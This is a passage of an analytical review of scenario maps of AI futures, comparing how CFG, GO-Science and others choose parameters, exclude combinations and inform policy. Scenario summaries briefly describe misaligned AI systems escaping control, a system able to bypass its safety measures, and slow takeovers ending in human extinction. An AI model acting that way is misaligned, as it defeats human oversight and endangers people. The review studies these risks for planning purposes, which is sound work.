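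The same feature can be an input in one study and an outcome in another. CFG treats state rivalry as a parameter, whereas RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, treats the balance of power as an outcome of AGI. Geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises three of its eight scenarios. In *Cold War 2*, decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In *The New '90s*, centralised development strengthens the United States, and others trail. A centralised project in China would have the opposite effect, so centralisation alone doesn't determine who gains. In *The Corked Bottle*, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

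In that last story, rivalry might make an accident more likely, the accident might lead to a halt, and the halt might reduce rivalry. The arrows in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks diagram form no loops, so it can't show this cycle without separate entries for rivalry before and after the accident. A morphological map avoids the problem because it records only the end state.

### Facts about the world and decisions

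Maas distinguishes strategic parameters from levers, which are tools that important actors can use to change the parameters, each other's decisions or the outcome itself. In practice the two overlap. Katzke points out that a feature one actor has to accept may be a lever for another. For instance, the company that trained the best American models decides whether to release their weights, and a ministry in The Hague has to accept that decision.

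An actor can block some features that it cannot bring about alone. CFG's multilateral agreement must include the United States, the EU and China, so any of the three can ensure a "no" by refusing to sign, but a "yes" requires all of them. An EU official will overestimate her influence if she treats the agreement as a policy option, and underestimate it if she treats the agreement as outside her control.

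It is best to leave the map user's own decisions out of the parameters. Suppose a government is deciding whether to seek a treaty. Half of CFG's original 512 configurations include one, so the government should take the 256 combinations of the other eight parameters and compare each with and without a treaty, rather than evaluate its treaty policy across all 512. This comparison is still too simple if the treaty changes the other parameters. CFG predicts that an agreement would reduce the incentive to race, so a future with intense rivalry and no treaty may need to be compared with one that has a treaty and less rivalry.

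Kilian and colleagues partly made this separation by putting five of their 14 parameters in a group called "control", which they described as the main area that policy can directly influence. The five have 324 combinations, and the other nine have 46,656. But the control group includes which region leads in AI and whether current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. A government can subsidise its own industry or fund research, but it can't choose either outcome. Only the two governance parameters are close to being decisions, and companies mostly make one of those.

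Three of the eight studies leave the user's decision out of the parameters, which makes it much easier to see what that decision contributes. Hua and Belfield ask how a given law performs, Mengesha and colleagues ask what a given government capability would achieve, and the *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies.

Maas's governance parameters suggest another way to handle the problem. They describe how effective governance would be, including the barriers it faces, whereas the maps mostly record whether governance happened. A government could use a parameter such as "states can verify each other's compliance" to judge when a treaty is worth pursuing, but not "there is a treaty", which only records that one was reached.

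### How finely to divide a parameter

Hua and Belfield's map has 486 configurations, from five parameters with three or more values each. CFG has nearly the same number, 512, from nine parameters with two values each. Adding a third value to one of CFG's parameters would raise its total to 768, and adding a third value to all nine would raise it to 19,683.

A parameter with only two values can separate similar futures and group quite different ones. CFG counts a developer with a thirteen-month lead as a front-runner, but not one with an eleven-month lead. This cutoff matters little if most futures are far from it, but alignment is harder to divide in two. Clarke and Martin treat one kind of alignment, how well a system's training objective matches what people really want, as a matter of degree. In the mildest of the slow takeovers they discuss, AI systems pursue reasonable but imperfect measures,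 such as less reported crime. Clarke and Martin put the chance that some people survive, though with little power, at perhaps 50 per cent. In a harsher one, developers train systems only to maximise production, and human extinction is the only likely outcome. The harsher case also brings more serious accidents early on, which would serve as warnings, but it leaves less time to act on them. A yes-or-no parameter marks both cases as failures, even though a government would need to respond to them differently.

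A single alignment value for the whole world also excludes cases where some advanced systems are aligned and others aren't. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* acknowledges that it ignores these cases and that its logic is "more binary than we think is justified". Such a mix is easy to imagine if several companies use different training methods. A third value, "some systems are aligned", would cover it.

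Thresholds that go out of date, like CFG's for open-weight models, have caused trouble before. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which at first defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to change the figure six times within a decade.

Each extra value adds so much work that analysts should include one only where it would change a decision. A middle value for alignment would do so, and so would the nationality of a front-runner. It is harder to see what a government would do differently if AI agents could reliably complete tasks of seven steps instead of five.

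### Why overlapping parameters inflate the count

Suppose an analyst with the 32-configuration toy map adds a sixth parameter that always has the same value as takeoff speed. The map now has 64 configurations. Half are contradictory, because the two parameters disagree, and the other half are the original 32 futures with a redundant value added. Most real overlaps are partial. If two yes-or-no parameters agree nine times out of ten, they still form four combinations, but the two in which they agree account for 90 per cent of the probability.

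In Hua and Belfield's map, the number of actors and their relationship partly overlap in this way. For a lone developer, the six values of the last parameter reduce to two, company or state. The 162 configurations with a single actor therefore describe only 54 different futures, and the whole map describes 378 different futures instead of 486.

Parameters with different names can have overlapping definitions. Katzke quotes the 2022 expert survey, which defines the timeline as the duration of the transition once AI is capable enough, and takeoff as the rate of change as capability rises. Read literally, these are nearly the same, since a faster transition takes less time. The timeline's values run from under 20 years to over 40, so respondents may well have read it as the time until advanced AI arrives. If they followed the definition instead, the 12 combinations of timeline and takeoff describe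 far fewer than 12 different futures.

Overlap also distorts the later step of grouping similar configurations. CFG has three parameters on competition: the size of the US lead over China, whether there is a front-runner, and the rivalry between the two governments. Two futures with different competitive situations can differ on all three, while two futures that differ in whether anyone has solved alignment may differ on just one. Grouping by the number of shared values would separate the first pair and merge the second, although the difference in alignment may matter far more. CFG avoided this problem by grouping its configurations by judgement.

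### What most maps leave out

None of the eight studies gives public opposition to AI its own parameter. GO-Science came closest in 2023 by including public sentiment in its parameter for use. CFG considered a public backlash, which it defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. It dropped this because it saw a backlash as a cause of other developments, making developers more likely to stop building larger models and governments more likely to sign a treaty.

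That reason is weaker than it looks, because a backlash could also keep people from using AI, and CFG dropped adoption as well. The definition is also too strict to cover the more probable cases, in which a large minority opposes AI and politicians respond. Maas's review of the field, *Advanced AI Governance* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), lists people's perceptions of AI and their trust in its developers among the governance parameters. On that view, public opinion helps determine which policies are possible, which is a good reason to give it a parameter.

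The moral status of AI systems is missing too. CFG considered including whether at least half of Americans perceive AI systems as conscious, but dropped it because it would mostly affect the likelihood and details of a treaty. That parameter concerns public belief, which is separate from whether AI systems really have interests that count. Researchers have considered this second question. Maas's survey of terms includes the "robot rights catastrophe", in which a society has to decide how to treat AI systems without knowing whether they deserve rights, and so probably makes a serious mistake in one direction or the other.

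Moral status would be an odd parameter, because it could vary without changing any event in the story. A future in which obedient AI systems do most of the work and everyone is rich looks excellent on all of these maps. If those systems can suffer, the same future might be terrible. Katzke similarly warns that the strategy that most reduces existential risk may not have the best results overall, partly because AI systems might come to matter morally. Adding a yes-or-no parameter for moral status would double the number of configurations, and a consistency check would remove hardly any of them, because either value would be compatible with almost everything else. It would be simpler to leave the map as it is and evaluate each finished scenario twice, once assuming that its AI systems matter morally and once assuming that they don't.

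## Which combinations are excluded, and on what grounds

Hardly any of the futures missing from the AI maps are self-contradictory. A planner needs to know why a future was left out, because she can ignore one that contradicts itself but may still have to prepare for one that the mapmakers merely thought unlikely or uninteresting.

### Four reasons to leave a future out

Ritchey's three grounds apply to the consistency check, but mapmakers also drop futures later, when they choose which ones to write up. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, analysts look for finished scenarios that are plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision at hand, and challenging to what the organisation expects. The set should also be differentiated, with scenarios that differ in structure rather than varying one base case. Mapmakers may therefore exclude a future for lacking relevance, challenge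 or differentiation even though it could still happen.

The known exclusions have four kinds of ground:

| Ground | Exclusions |
|---|---|
| Contradiction by definition | two values of the same parameter (all maps); an American front-runner with a narrow US lead (Centre for Future Generations) |
| Belief about how AI or politics works | US–China rivalry without automated research (Centre for Future Generations); probably all 19 combinations eliminated in the UK's 2023 check (GO-Science); long timelines with a fast takeoff (*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*) |
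| Lack of interest to the user | unsolved alignment without automated research, and open weights without large-scale misuse (Centre for Future Generations); benign futures (GO-Science, 2023); milder crises (Mengesha and colleagues) |
| Variety in the final set | eight combinations that lost the experts' vote (GO-Science, 2023); *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, merged into a similar scenario (GO-Science, 2026) |

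Two values of the same parameter exclude each other in any morphological map, so those exclusions provide no information about AI. There is only one contradiction between different parameters. For futures without a treaty, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead, but the two conflict only if the front-runner is American.

CFG excluded most of the combinations missing from its map because it considered them of little interest. Its four exclusion rules together remove 302 of the 512 combinations. The two rules that CFG justified by relevance would remove 224 on their own, whichever way the rule on open weights is coded.

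GO-Science described the combinations it eliminated in 2023 as particularly implausible or incoherent, which merges two grounds. Its published definitions suggest that the reason was implausibility, because none of the 40 pairs contradicts itself. Even the pair closest to a contradiction, lower use with less safety, is consistent. Lower use means that AI is less embedded in daily life, and less safety means that some critical systems depend on AI. Both could be true of a country that ran its power grid with AI while few households used it, and the experts listed this pair among the most coherent.

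Some futures are excluded by assumption, before the consistency check. In 2023, GO-Science named four developments that it considered fairly certain and assumed, to some extent, in every scenario: frontier models keep improving, a few companies stay at or near the frontier, AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and more services use machine learning. Open-source developers could take the lead in these scenarios, but GO-Science expected the big companies to catch up quickly. A future in which the big companies fail to catch up was therefore ruled out without anyone checking whether a pair of values was consistent.

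In 2026, GO-Science suggested that departments bring such futures back into consideration by testing their plans against shocks as well as scenarios. One example of a shock is an outsider gaining a lead that the big technology companies fail to close.

### Why a missing scenario may still happen

Abdelwahed and colleagues simplify a 1972 exercise at the oil company Shell to two uncertainties: whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether the Middle East stays at peace. They work through two of the four possible outcomes. In one, war breaks out and the united cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits, peace holds and the economy grows. They leave out the other two because an analyst would find them less insightful. One of the omitted outcomes, a united cartel in a peaceful region, was what Shell's own "surprise-free" scenario projected at the time.

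The AI maps omit futures in the same way. Eight combinations passed GO-Science's consistency check but lost its vote. CFG merged its 210 surviving combinations into about ten groups.

Users sometimes narrow the set again, as the UK's Department of Health and Social Care did when it adapted the 2026 scenarios to plan for health and care. It kept *Augmented Growth*, *Transformation Economy* and *Take-Off*, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. According to GO-Science, the department assumed highly capable AI because it wanted to know how the health system would use and govern it. Officials who see only the adapted version will not see a slowdown scenario, even though nobody judged a slowdown impossible.

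### Where the maps disagree

In *Augmented Growth*, AI can automate most tasks a remote worker could do, but unemployment stays stable and real wages in exposed jobs grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. CFG's map has little room for this future because CFG treated unemployment as largely a result of how autonomous AI systems are.

GO-Science's own notes also make the combination doubtful, because they link higher capability, adoption and security to more labour displacement. *Augmented Growth* scores 3, 4 and 5 on those parameters but only 2 for displacement, mainly because legal and social barriers keep people involved.

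The evidence that GO-Science cites is mixed. In one study, 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better. But 79 per cent of conversations with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code involved automating a task, and 21 per cent involved helping a person do it. GO-Science also warns that the obstacles to replacing workers may not last through the 2030s. The combination therefore seems possible in 2030 but much more doubtful in 2040, so two maps that describe different years could treat it differently without disagreeing about AI.

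The UK and CFG maps both lack a future with powerful open-weight models and little misuse. CFG left it out because it was less relevant to policy, not because it was unlikely. GO-Science never said it had excluded such a future, but the three UK scenarios that score 5 for access, two from 2023 and one from 2026, all score 1 or 2 for safety or security. GO-Science notes that open models are harder to monitor and that users can remove their safeguards, but also that outsiders can test and study them more easily. Readers who compare the two maps might conclude that experts agree open models lead to disaster, but neither organisation has claimed that.

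CFG excluded both unsolved alignment and an arms race from worlds without automated AI research. *Open Frontier*, a scenario from the UK's 2026 set, conflicts with both exclusions. In it, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, misaligned systems occasionally escape control, the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and state cyberattacks are escalating.

The severity of the conflict depends on the thresholds. CFG requires only a threefold speed-up in research for automation. If AI can speed up research that much in *Open Frontier*, the scenario passes both rules. GO-Science gives no figure for the speed-up, so readers can't tell whether it does.

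### Testing exclusions against real events

One real case of an excluded pair is enough to disprove an exclusion based on belief. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their scenario software in a similar way. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and had it generate every outcome it could reach within five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of war and peace. The software reached eight. Each of the three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years appears at the end of a scenario.

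A similar test on shipping routes reproduced the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules after these events, so the test was easier than forecasting. CFG finished its map in April 2025, so readers can check its exclusions against later events.

#### Has the rivalry between governments come first?

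CFG's threshold requires both governments to have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI, such as investments of over $10 billion or far-reaching public-private partnerships. China has probably done this. CFG itself reported a Chinese state investment plan, and in June 2026 GO-Science described the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as effectively public-private partnerships.

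It is less clear whether the United States meets its part of CFG's definition of a race. GO-Science wrote that the United States favoured private innovation, new infrastructure and closer links with defence, and that it was uncertain whether governments would take more control of AI companies. The military contracts GO-Science mentions were worth millions of pounds, far below CFG's threshold. A race had begun in the ordinary sense, though, and GO-Science referred to "arms race" dynamics "as we see today".

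#### Has AI automated AI research?

The evidence that GO-Science reviewed in June 2026 points to partial automation. Leading developers were already using AI to speed up key parts of their research, and AI had enabled at least one moderate breakthrough in the field. The length of the software tasks that the best models could complete with a success rate of about 50% had grown from about four minutes' work in March 2024 to 12 hours' work in February 2026.

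GO-Science thought full automation would probably require AI that could also produce original insights and handle tasks whose results are hard to check. The software tasks are a limited guide to these abilities because their results are easy to check.

None of this evidence measures the speed of the whole research process. To make research three times as fast, AI would have to remove two-thirds of the time it takes. If, for example, AI instantly finished tasks that now take a quarter of that time, and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. Experiments still take time to run, and someone has to decide which ones are worth running. GO-Science warns that decision-making could become the bottleneck in highly automated laboratories.

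Companies that were speeding up only parts of the process probably hadn't reached a threefold speed-up overall by mid-2026. They could still have crossed CFG's threshold, because it concerns what AI agents could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. A laboratory that was slow to reorganise its work could cross the threshold without noticing.

If research wasn't yet automated, the race in the ordinary sense started before automation. This counts against CFG's argument that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without rapid gains from automated research. It doesn't refute the exclusion as CFG defined it, because it's still unclear whether the United States has met its half of the rivalry threshold.

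#### Does anyone have a year's lead?

No developer seems to have had one in mid-2026, at least among released models. GO-Science reported that the leading systems were closely matched and that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about three months. Chinese companies had been releasing open-weight models close behind the best systems since January 2025. This suggests that the American lead over China was well under a year, which is narrow by the definition in CFG's table.

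Unreleased models could change both answers. CFG's definition compares developers, and a developer may keep its best system unreleased for months. To be certain, an analyst would need to know which systems every leading laboratory was running internally.

This part of CFG's map therefore passes, but the test is weak. CFG excluded the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, and we can't tell whether that exclusion was right from a world without a front-runner.

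#### How far behind are open-weight models?

GO-Science called the future of the three-month gap uncertain. In its own *Transformation Economy* scenario, open-weight models are about 18 months behind by 2030.

CFG's threshold for open weights, however, is whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, not how far open models lag. CFG estimates that the largest training runs would have passed that size in 2025 even in its slowest scenario, so an open model only a few months behind might have passed it too. But DeepSeek trained a competitive model at a fraction of its Western rivals' cost, so a model's abilities don't reliably indicate how much computing power was used to train it.

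The guardrails threshold is even harder to apply, because it depends on preventing misuse on a scale such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. GO-Science's evidence up to June 2026 includes an espionage campaign that was 80 to 90 per cent automated, but no disaster on that scale. The absence of a disaster might mean that the safeguards work, or that nobody capable has tried hard enough to get round them.

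#### A map that excludes the present

CFG's first rule removed 128 combinations on grounds of relevance. The world of mid-2026 was among them if alignment was unsolved and AI research wasn't automated. GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that there was no known method for reliably aligning AI systems with their operators' intentions. CFG's standard for alignment is harder to meet, because it also covers systems whose work people can no longer judge.

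| CFG parameter | Mid-2026, by CFG's threshold | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | probably no | abilities that companies haven't put to use |
| Scalable alignment | no | a method that nobody has published |
| US–China rivalry | unclear | whether American projects count |
| Clear front-runner | no | unreleased models |
| Narrow US lead | yes | unreleased models |
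| Powerful open weights | unclear | the computing power used in training |
| Guardrails against misuse | unclear | a serious attempt to defeat them |

CFG could fairly answer that its map describes where AI ends up, and that the world is only passing through this combination. In the Shell example, a divided cartel can't keep up an embargo, but a united cartel can impose one and split afterwards. A rule about end states would exclude only futures that end with both a divided cartel and an embargo. Abdelwahed and colleagues' software checks every step of the story, and would reject a version in which the embargo continued after the split. A map of end states needs a date, such as 2030, so that readers know when its exclusions apply.

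### Who judges whether two values fit together

CFG's staff chose what to exclude in internal discussions, while GO-Science used workshops. Kilian and colleagues averaged ratings of individual values, so nobody judged pairs of values. More recently, researchers have tried using language models for part of the work.

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, used Anthropic's Claude to help check a map of Earth's technology a thousand years from now. They wanted to know what traces of technology astronomers might look for on other planets. Their first matrix describes society:

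| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Economy | scarcity or non-scarcity |
| Politics | rule by one, few, all or none |
| Social structure | hierarchical or distributed |

The three parameters give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations and 20 pairs of values from different parameters. Claude wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. The researchers reviewed and corrected the arguments and scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3, which removed eight of the 20 pairs and left three of the 16 combinations.

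The surviving combinations contain only eight of the 12 pairs that passed. The other four pairs are acceptable on their own but conflict with every available value of the remaining parameter. No combination with "rule by none" survived, so every future on the map includes organised global politics. A political theorist might object to that, and could find the judgements to dispute in the published scores.

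A second matrix, covering technology, has 360 combinations and 113 pairs. Haqq-Misra and colleagues kept only pairs with a score of 3, which removed 50 pairs and left 11 combinations. They noted that any reduction was useful because this matrix was larger, so the stricter cut-off may partly reflect their workload. They had kept pairs with moderate consistency in the first matrix but excluded them from the second, where they described the rejected pairs as "inconsistent or unlikely".

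Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved a lot of time but also made mistakes. Using it to argue for and against each pair was sensible, because an argument is easier to check than a score. A person who reads the arguments may notice a possibility she had missed, whereas a score of 1 or 2 alone gives her no reasoning to examine. But a fluent argument could also persuade her too easily. To test for this, a second group could score the same pairs without seeing the arguments.

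*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) gives the model a larger role. In its example on German energy policy, one model plays five experts with different specialities, who argue and then agree on scores. For every ordered pair of parameters, the panel scores how strongly each value of one supports or hinders each value of the other, and adds a level of confidence. Scoring both directions doubles the number of cells, so a map with five two-valued parameters would have 80 instead of 40. But the extra scores could distinguish "automated research makes rivalry more likely" from "rivalry makes automated research more likely", which CFG's single exclusion does not separate.

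One model simulates all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different training. The paper suggests using a different model for each expert. This would help only partly, because models trained on much the same texts may share assumptions about AI and politics. Abdelwahed and colleagues also warn that when language models write whole scenarios, the stories read smoothly but often become inconsistent. People should therefore make the final decision on each pair, especially when the pair rests on a contested belief.

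Mengesha and colleagues propose dividing the work of rating government capabilities in a way that would also suit a consistency check. One person argues the case in words and another turns every argument into a score, so that differences between experts don't come from using the scale differently. Several people also assess some of the same cases, to measure how far they agree. For AI maps, those shared cases should include the disputed pairs, such as an arms race without automated research. Agreement on an easy pair, such as slow AI progress with low job losses, would be little evidence of the judges' quality.

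### What a map has to publish

GO-Science published its parameters and final scores, but not its exclusions. CFG published its exclusions and the reasons for them, but left out the surviving combinations and how it grouped them. Haqq-Misra and colleagues published the score of every pair, the surviving combinations and a link to their data, so a reader can lower the cut-off in the paper's second matrix from 3 to 2 and see which excluded futures would survive.

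To let others check its work, a map should include:

- the definition of every value, with a date and a threshold where possible
- the exact values in each exclusion, with its ground, the reason and who made the judgement
- the surviving configurations, and which of them each scenario represents
- the reason for leaving out each surviving group that has no scenario

Most of this fits on a few pages. An entry for CFG's exclusion on rivalry could look like this:

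| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Excluded values | US–China rivalry: yes; automated AI research: no |
| Ground | belief about politics |
| Reason | governments won't treat AI as a security priority without rapid gains from automated research |
| Judged by | CFG staff, 2024–2025 |
| Suggested mark | possible but doubtful |
| Effect of lifting it | 252 configurations instead of 210 |
| Evidence that would overturn it | both governments launch projects that meet the threshold before AI can triple the speed of research |

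The last line gives the mapmakers a reason to reconsider the exclusion. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revisiting scenarios at signposts agreed in advance. They cite American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s that kept shaping a list of government capabilities long after the threats had changed.

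## What the maps have contributed to strategy and risk analysis

Governments want maps of AI futures mainly to help them make better decisions. Officials have discussed and adapted several maps, but there is much less evidence that a map has changed what a government did.

### Use by governments

GO-Science says departments across the UK government have widely used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. It does not list the policies or say what changed. It credits 20 departments and agencies, from the Treasury to the National Crime Agency, with contributing to the scenarios, but this does not show that they used the scenarios to test policies.

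The best-documented user is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three of the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. This shows that the department found them worth the effort, but not that they changed any health policy. Because few ministers want to publish a test that their policy failed, departments may also have acted on stress tests without saying so.

Coverage of the 2026 set mostly repeated its advice. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions that departments should ask, such as what to monitor to tell which future is arriving, but names no department that has answered them. Londonderry's chamber of commerce recommended that local businesses use the GO-Science scenarios to plan staffing, skills and investment.

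The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote on a funding page, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, that its scenarios had already influenced thinking among OECD officials, European Commission staff and national governments. Its final report of July 2026 describes briefings and interactive sessions with similar audiences. Neither text names a decision that followed, and applicants for funding have a reason to describe their influence generously. CFG does report that officials' questions in these sessions helped it update the scenarios.

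Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario workshop in March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives worked through five futures, which the organisers had built from three variables: how fast capabilities grow, whether people can control the systems, and how many developers are at the frontier. The report cites CFG's scenarios as an example of similar work, but CFG published them four months after the workshop, so they probably didn't shape it.

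### Choosing twenty policies with a map

The clearest recorded use of a map to choose policies is *AI Preparedness*, for which the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used its own map. CFG compiled more than 40 options for Europe, partly from its scenario work and partly from *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*. Seven staff members independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and assessed how it would perform in each of the five scenarios. They recorded their confidence in each option and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to staff members' confidence and favourites.

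One of the 20 is a unified European capital market. CFG considers it critical in *Big AI* and *Arms Race*, where developers need huge sums, and useful but less urgent in *Plateau*. Another is a partnership with countries such as the UK, Japan and India. This is essential in *Arms Race*, because the partners could pool their bargaining power over chips, but only moderately valuable in *Take-off*, where AI would advance too quickly for diplomacy to keep up.

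The exercise required CFG to explain when each policy would be most useful, which a plain list of recommendations wouldn't require. The map's effect on which policies CFG chose is harder to judge. CFG's annex explains the scoring but doesn't list the rejected options, so readers can't see whether any of them failed because of a particular scenario. Some of the chosen policies were already familiar. For the capital market, CFG cites the 2024 reports on the European economy by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, which diagnosed the problem without a map of AI futures.

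The people who scored the options worked for the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so an outside panel might have given different scores. CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective and that the method doesn't capture how one option's value depends on another's. The second limit matters because CFG also says the options work as a system, and that carrying out only some of them may not deliver even partial results.

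CFG rates six options as very urgent, but it is uncertain which six, because its summary and conclusion differ on two of them. The summary includes hiring AI experts into government and making open models harder to misuse. The conclusion instead lists simpler digital regulation and stronger European leverage over semiconductors.

### What members of the public thought of the 2023 scenarios

GO-Science also used its scenarios to find out what people want from AI. It and the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the research company Thinks to hold workshops with 32 people in three locations. Each person attended one session in person and another online. They began by discussing the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, then examined the five scenarios and revisited their priorities. In the second session they discussed which risks and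 opportunities mattered most and who should act on them.

| Scenario | Participants' main worry | How plausible they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | accidents and misuse | largely plausible; some thought it was already starting |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | job losses and inequality | inevitable, including the backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | sophisticated fraud and large-scale misuse | somewhat plausible if government regulates badly |
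| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | loss of human autonomy | mixed views |
| AI Disappoints | wasted resources | divided |

The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be useful but would accept less capable systems in return for safety, and they wanted safety measures to come before new capabilities. They found risks easier to imagine than benefits, although several hoped for medical advances. They held government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs, and supported stopping companies from making workers redundant.

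Participants' favourite scenario was *AI Disappoints*. GO-Science had left benign futures out of the set, so this doesn't show that they would choose weak AI over a future in which strong AI went well. But the gloomy selection can't account for all their caution, because the facilitators explained the omission and participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario. GO-Science warned that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been.

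What the public discussed also differed from what the experts had mapped. The facilitators defined a safe system as one unlikely to make mistakes or be misused, but the experts' safety parameter left misuse out, so the participants' first priority is closer to the security parameter of 2026. The summary of *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge* printed beside the participants' views describes a system that may be able to bypass its safety measures. The experts' version, in which the system may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully, is less alarming. If participants saw the stronger wording, their fear of losing control is unsurprising.

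### Did the common recommendations need a map?

GO-Science identified three "low regret" measures that should help in any of the 2023 scenarios: reducing bias in AI models, spreading AI skills, and strengthening international collaboration. Its report's concluding chapter adds a fourth, better technical safety, and calls all four "obvious things" that emerge from the scenarios.

Most people who follow AI policy could have written this list without a map. Neither bias nor skills has its own parameter, so the map can't distinguish futures where they matter a great deal from those where they hardly matter. Collaboration looks useful partly because no scenario has much of it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend skills and international cooperation in all or most futures, although their scenarios came from only three variables. The agreement makes the advice more credible, but it also suggests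 that the advice depends little on the choice of parameters.

The 2023 map was more useful for advice that depends on how several factors combine. *AI Disrupts the Workforce* scores 5 for safety and involves little malicious use, yet unemployment and poverty rise. GO-Science concluded that governments can't rely only on controlling AI systems and preventing misuse, because systems that work as intended can still do a lot of damage. This future would have counted as a good one if safety had been the map's measure of success.

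Another conclusion from *AI Disappoints* is that if investors abandon AI in the late 2020s, the UK might still benefit from keeping its skills and infrastructure, since progress could resume after 2030. A slowdown could also make global rules easier to agree on while making governments less interested in them. An expert could have thought of either point without a map, but a team that expected rapid progress would have had little reason to look for them.

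GO-Science's scenarios left the most disputed questions open: how accessible powerful models should be, whether development should slow down, and who should receive the benefits. The answers depend partly on people's values, which a consistency check can't determine.

### How the mapmakers influenced one another

Centre for Future Generations staff had already chosen morphological analysis when the UK report came out and, in their words, "further validated" the choice. *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, suggested parameters for their map, such as the availability of computing power and competition between organisations.

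CFG staff also met other researchers regularly through the AI Scenarios Network, which Convergence Analysis founded, and exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team. These contacts made it more likely that someone would catch a mistake, but they also make agreement between the resulting scenarios weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had never spoken.

Convergence Analysis says its work on scenario methods formed the basis for two later projects. The first, a study of US readiness for AI emergencies written with outside collaborators, covered loss of control, stolen models and AI-enabled bioweapons. The second was the Threshold 2030 conference, run with the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. For three AI trajectories, participants diagrammed economic causes and effects and made forecasts. The conference led to a 200-page report and to Convergence's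 project on economic policy after AGI.

Both projects used a few threats or trajectories rather than a large set of combinations. Convergence's most concrete policy influence came from a separate governance programme, whose report on registries of AI models it credits with informing a proposed US reporting rule and contributing wording to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Officials can copy a clause from a registry proposal into a regulation, but before they can use a scenario that way, someone has to turn it into a proposal.

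The 2022 expert survey by Kilian and colleagues has mainly contributed to discussions of method. Katzke objected that its scenarios are only as good as the forecasts behind them. A commenter on *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* replied that clusters of forecasts can predict better than the forecasts taken directly. That is possible if the clusters reveal a hidden question on which experts differ, such as whether current methods will scale. But Kilian and colleagues grouped pairs of values by average score, so their clusters don't correspond to groups of experts who share a view.

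Wider audiences usually encounter this work through the stories. In *Advanced AI Futures*, Wolf (2025) introduced the CFG scenarios to readers of a European AI site through CFG's two broad questions, about the pace of progress and the concentration of power. A reader who stops there gets something close to a two-by-two grid and won't learn which combinations of the nine parameters CFG excluded.

### Setting priorities without likelihoods

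GO-Science treated the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of the 2026 report, and CFG also declined to give probabilities. Critics can fairly object that a government with a limited budget needs to know which futures it should spend the most money preparing for.

The usual reply is that some policies are worth having in every scenario. This works for inexpensive measures with few drawbacks, but it favours policies that help a little everywhere over policies that help enormously in one future. Suppose a skills programme is worth 10 points in each of five scenarios, while a legal power to shut down data centres costs the same and is worth 80 points in a scenario like *Take-Off* but nothing in the other four. If a policy must help in every scenario, only the skills programme qualifies. The shutdown power has the higher average, 16 points to 10, but only because a simple average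 assumes that *Take-Off* has a probability of one in five.

The two policies are equally good if the probability of *Take-Off* is one in eight. An official choosing between them therefore needs to judge only whether *Take-Off* is more or less likely than that, and doesn't need a probability for every scenario. The map can help identify this judgement, but it can't show how likely *Take-Off* is.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota handle the problem by separating "no regrets" actions from "necessary bets", which are measures needed to prevent the worst outcome in a particular scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no regrets actions and only prepare the necessary bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may need to start on both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the stakes are so high. They consider the cost modest compared with the harm these measures might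 prevent.

This is a good argument for measures that can coexist, such as emergency plans and systems for monitoring AI progress. It doesn't help when the bets conflict. If AI progress stalls, the recommended bet is to speed up adoption by removing regulatory barriers. If AI comes close to human-level ability in all areas, governments may need international limits on how much of society they automate. A country can draft the limits while it encourages adoption, but it can't fully pursue both policies in the same industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall unlikely, and even a rough judgement like that would help a government choose.

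### How quickly the maps go out of date

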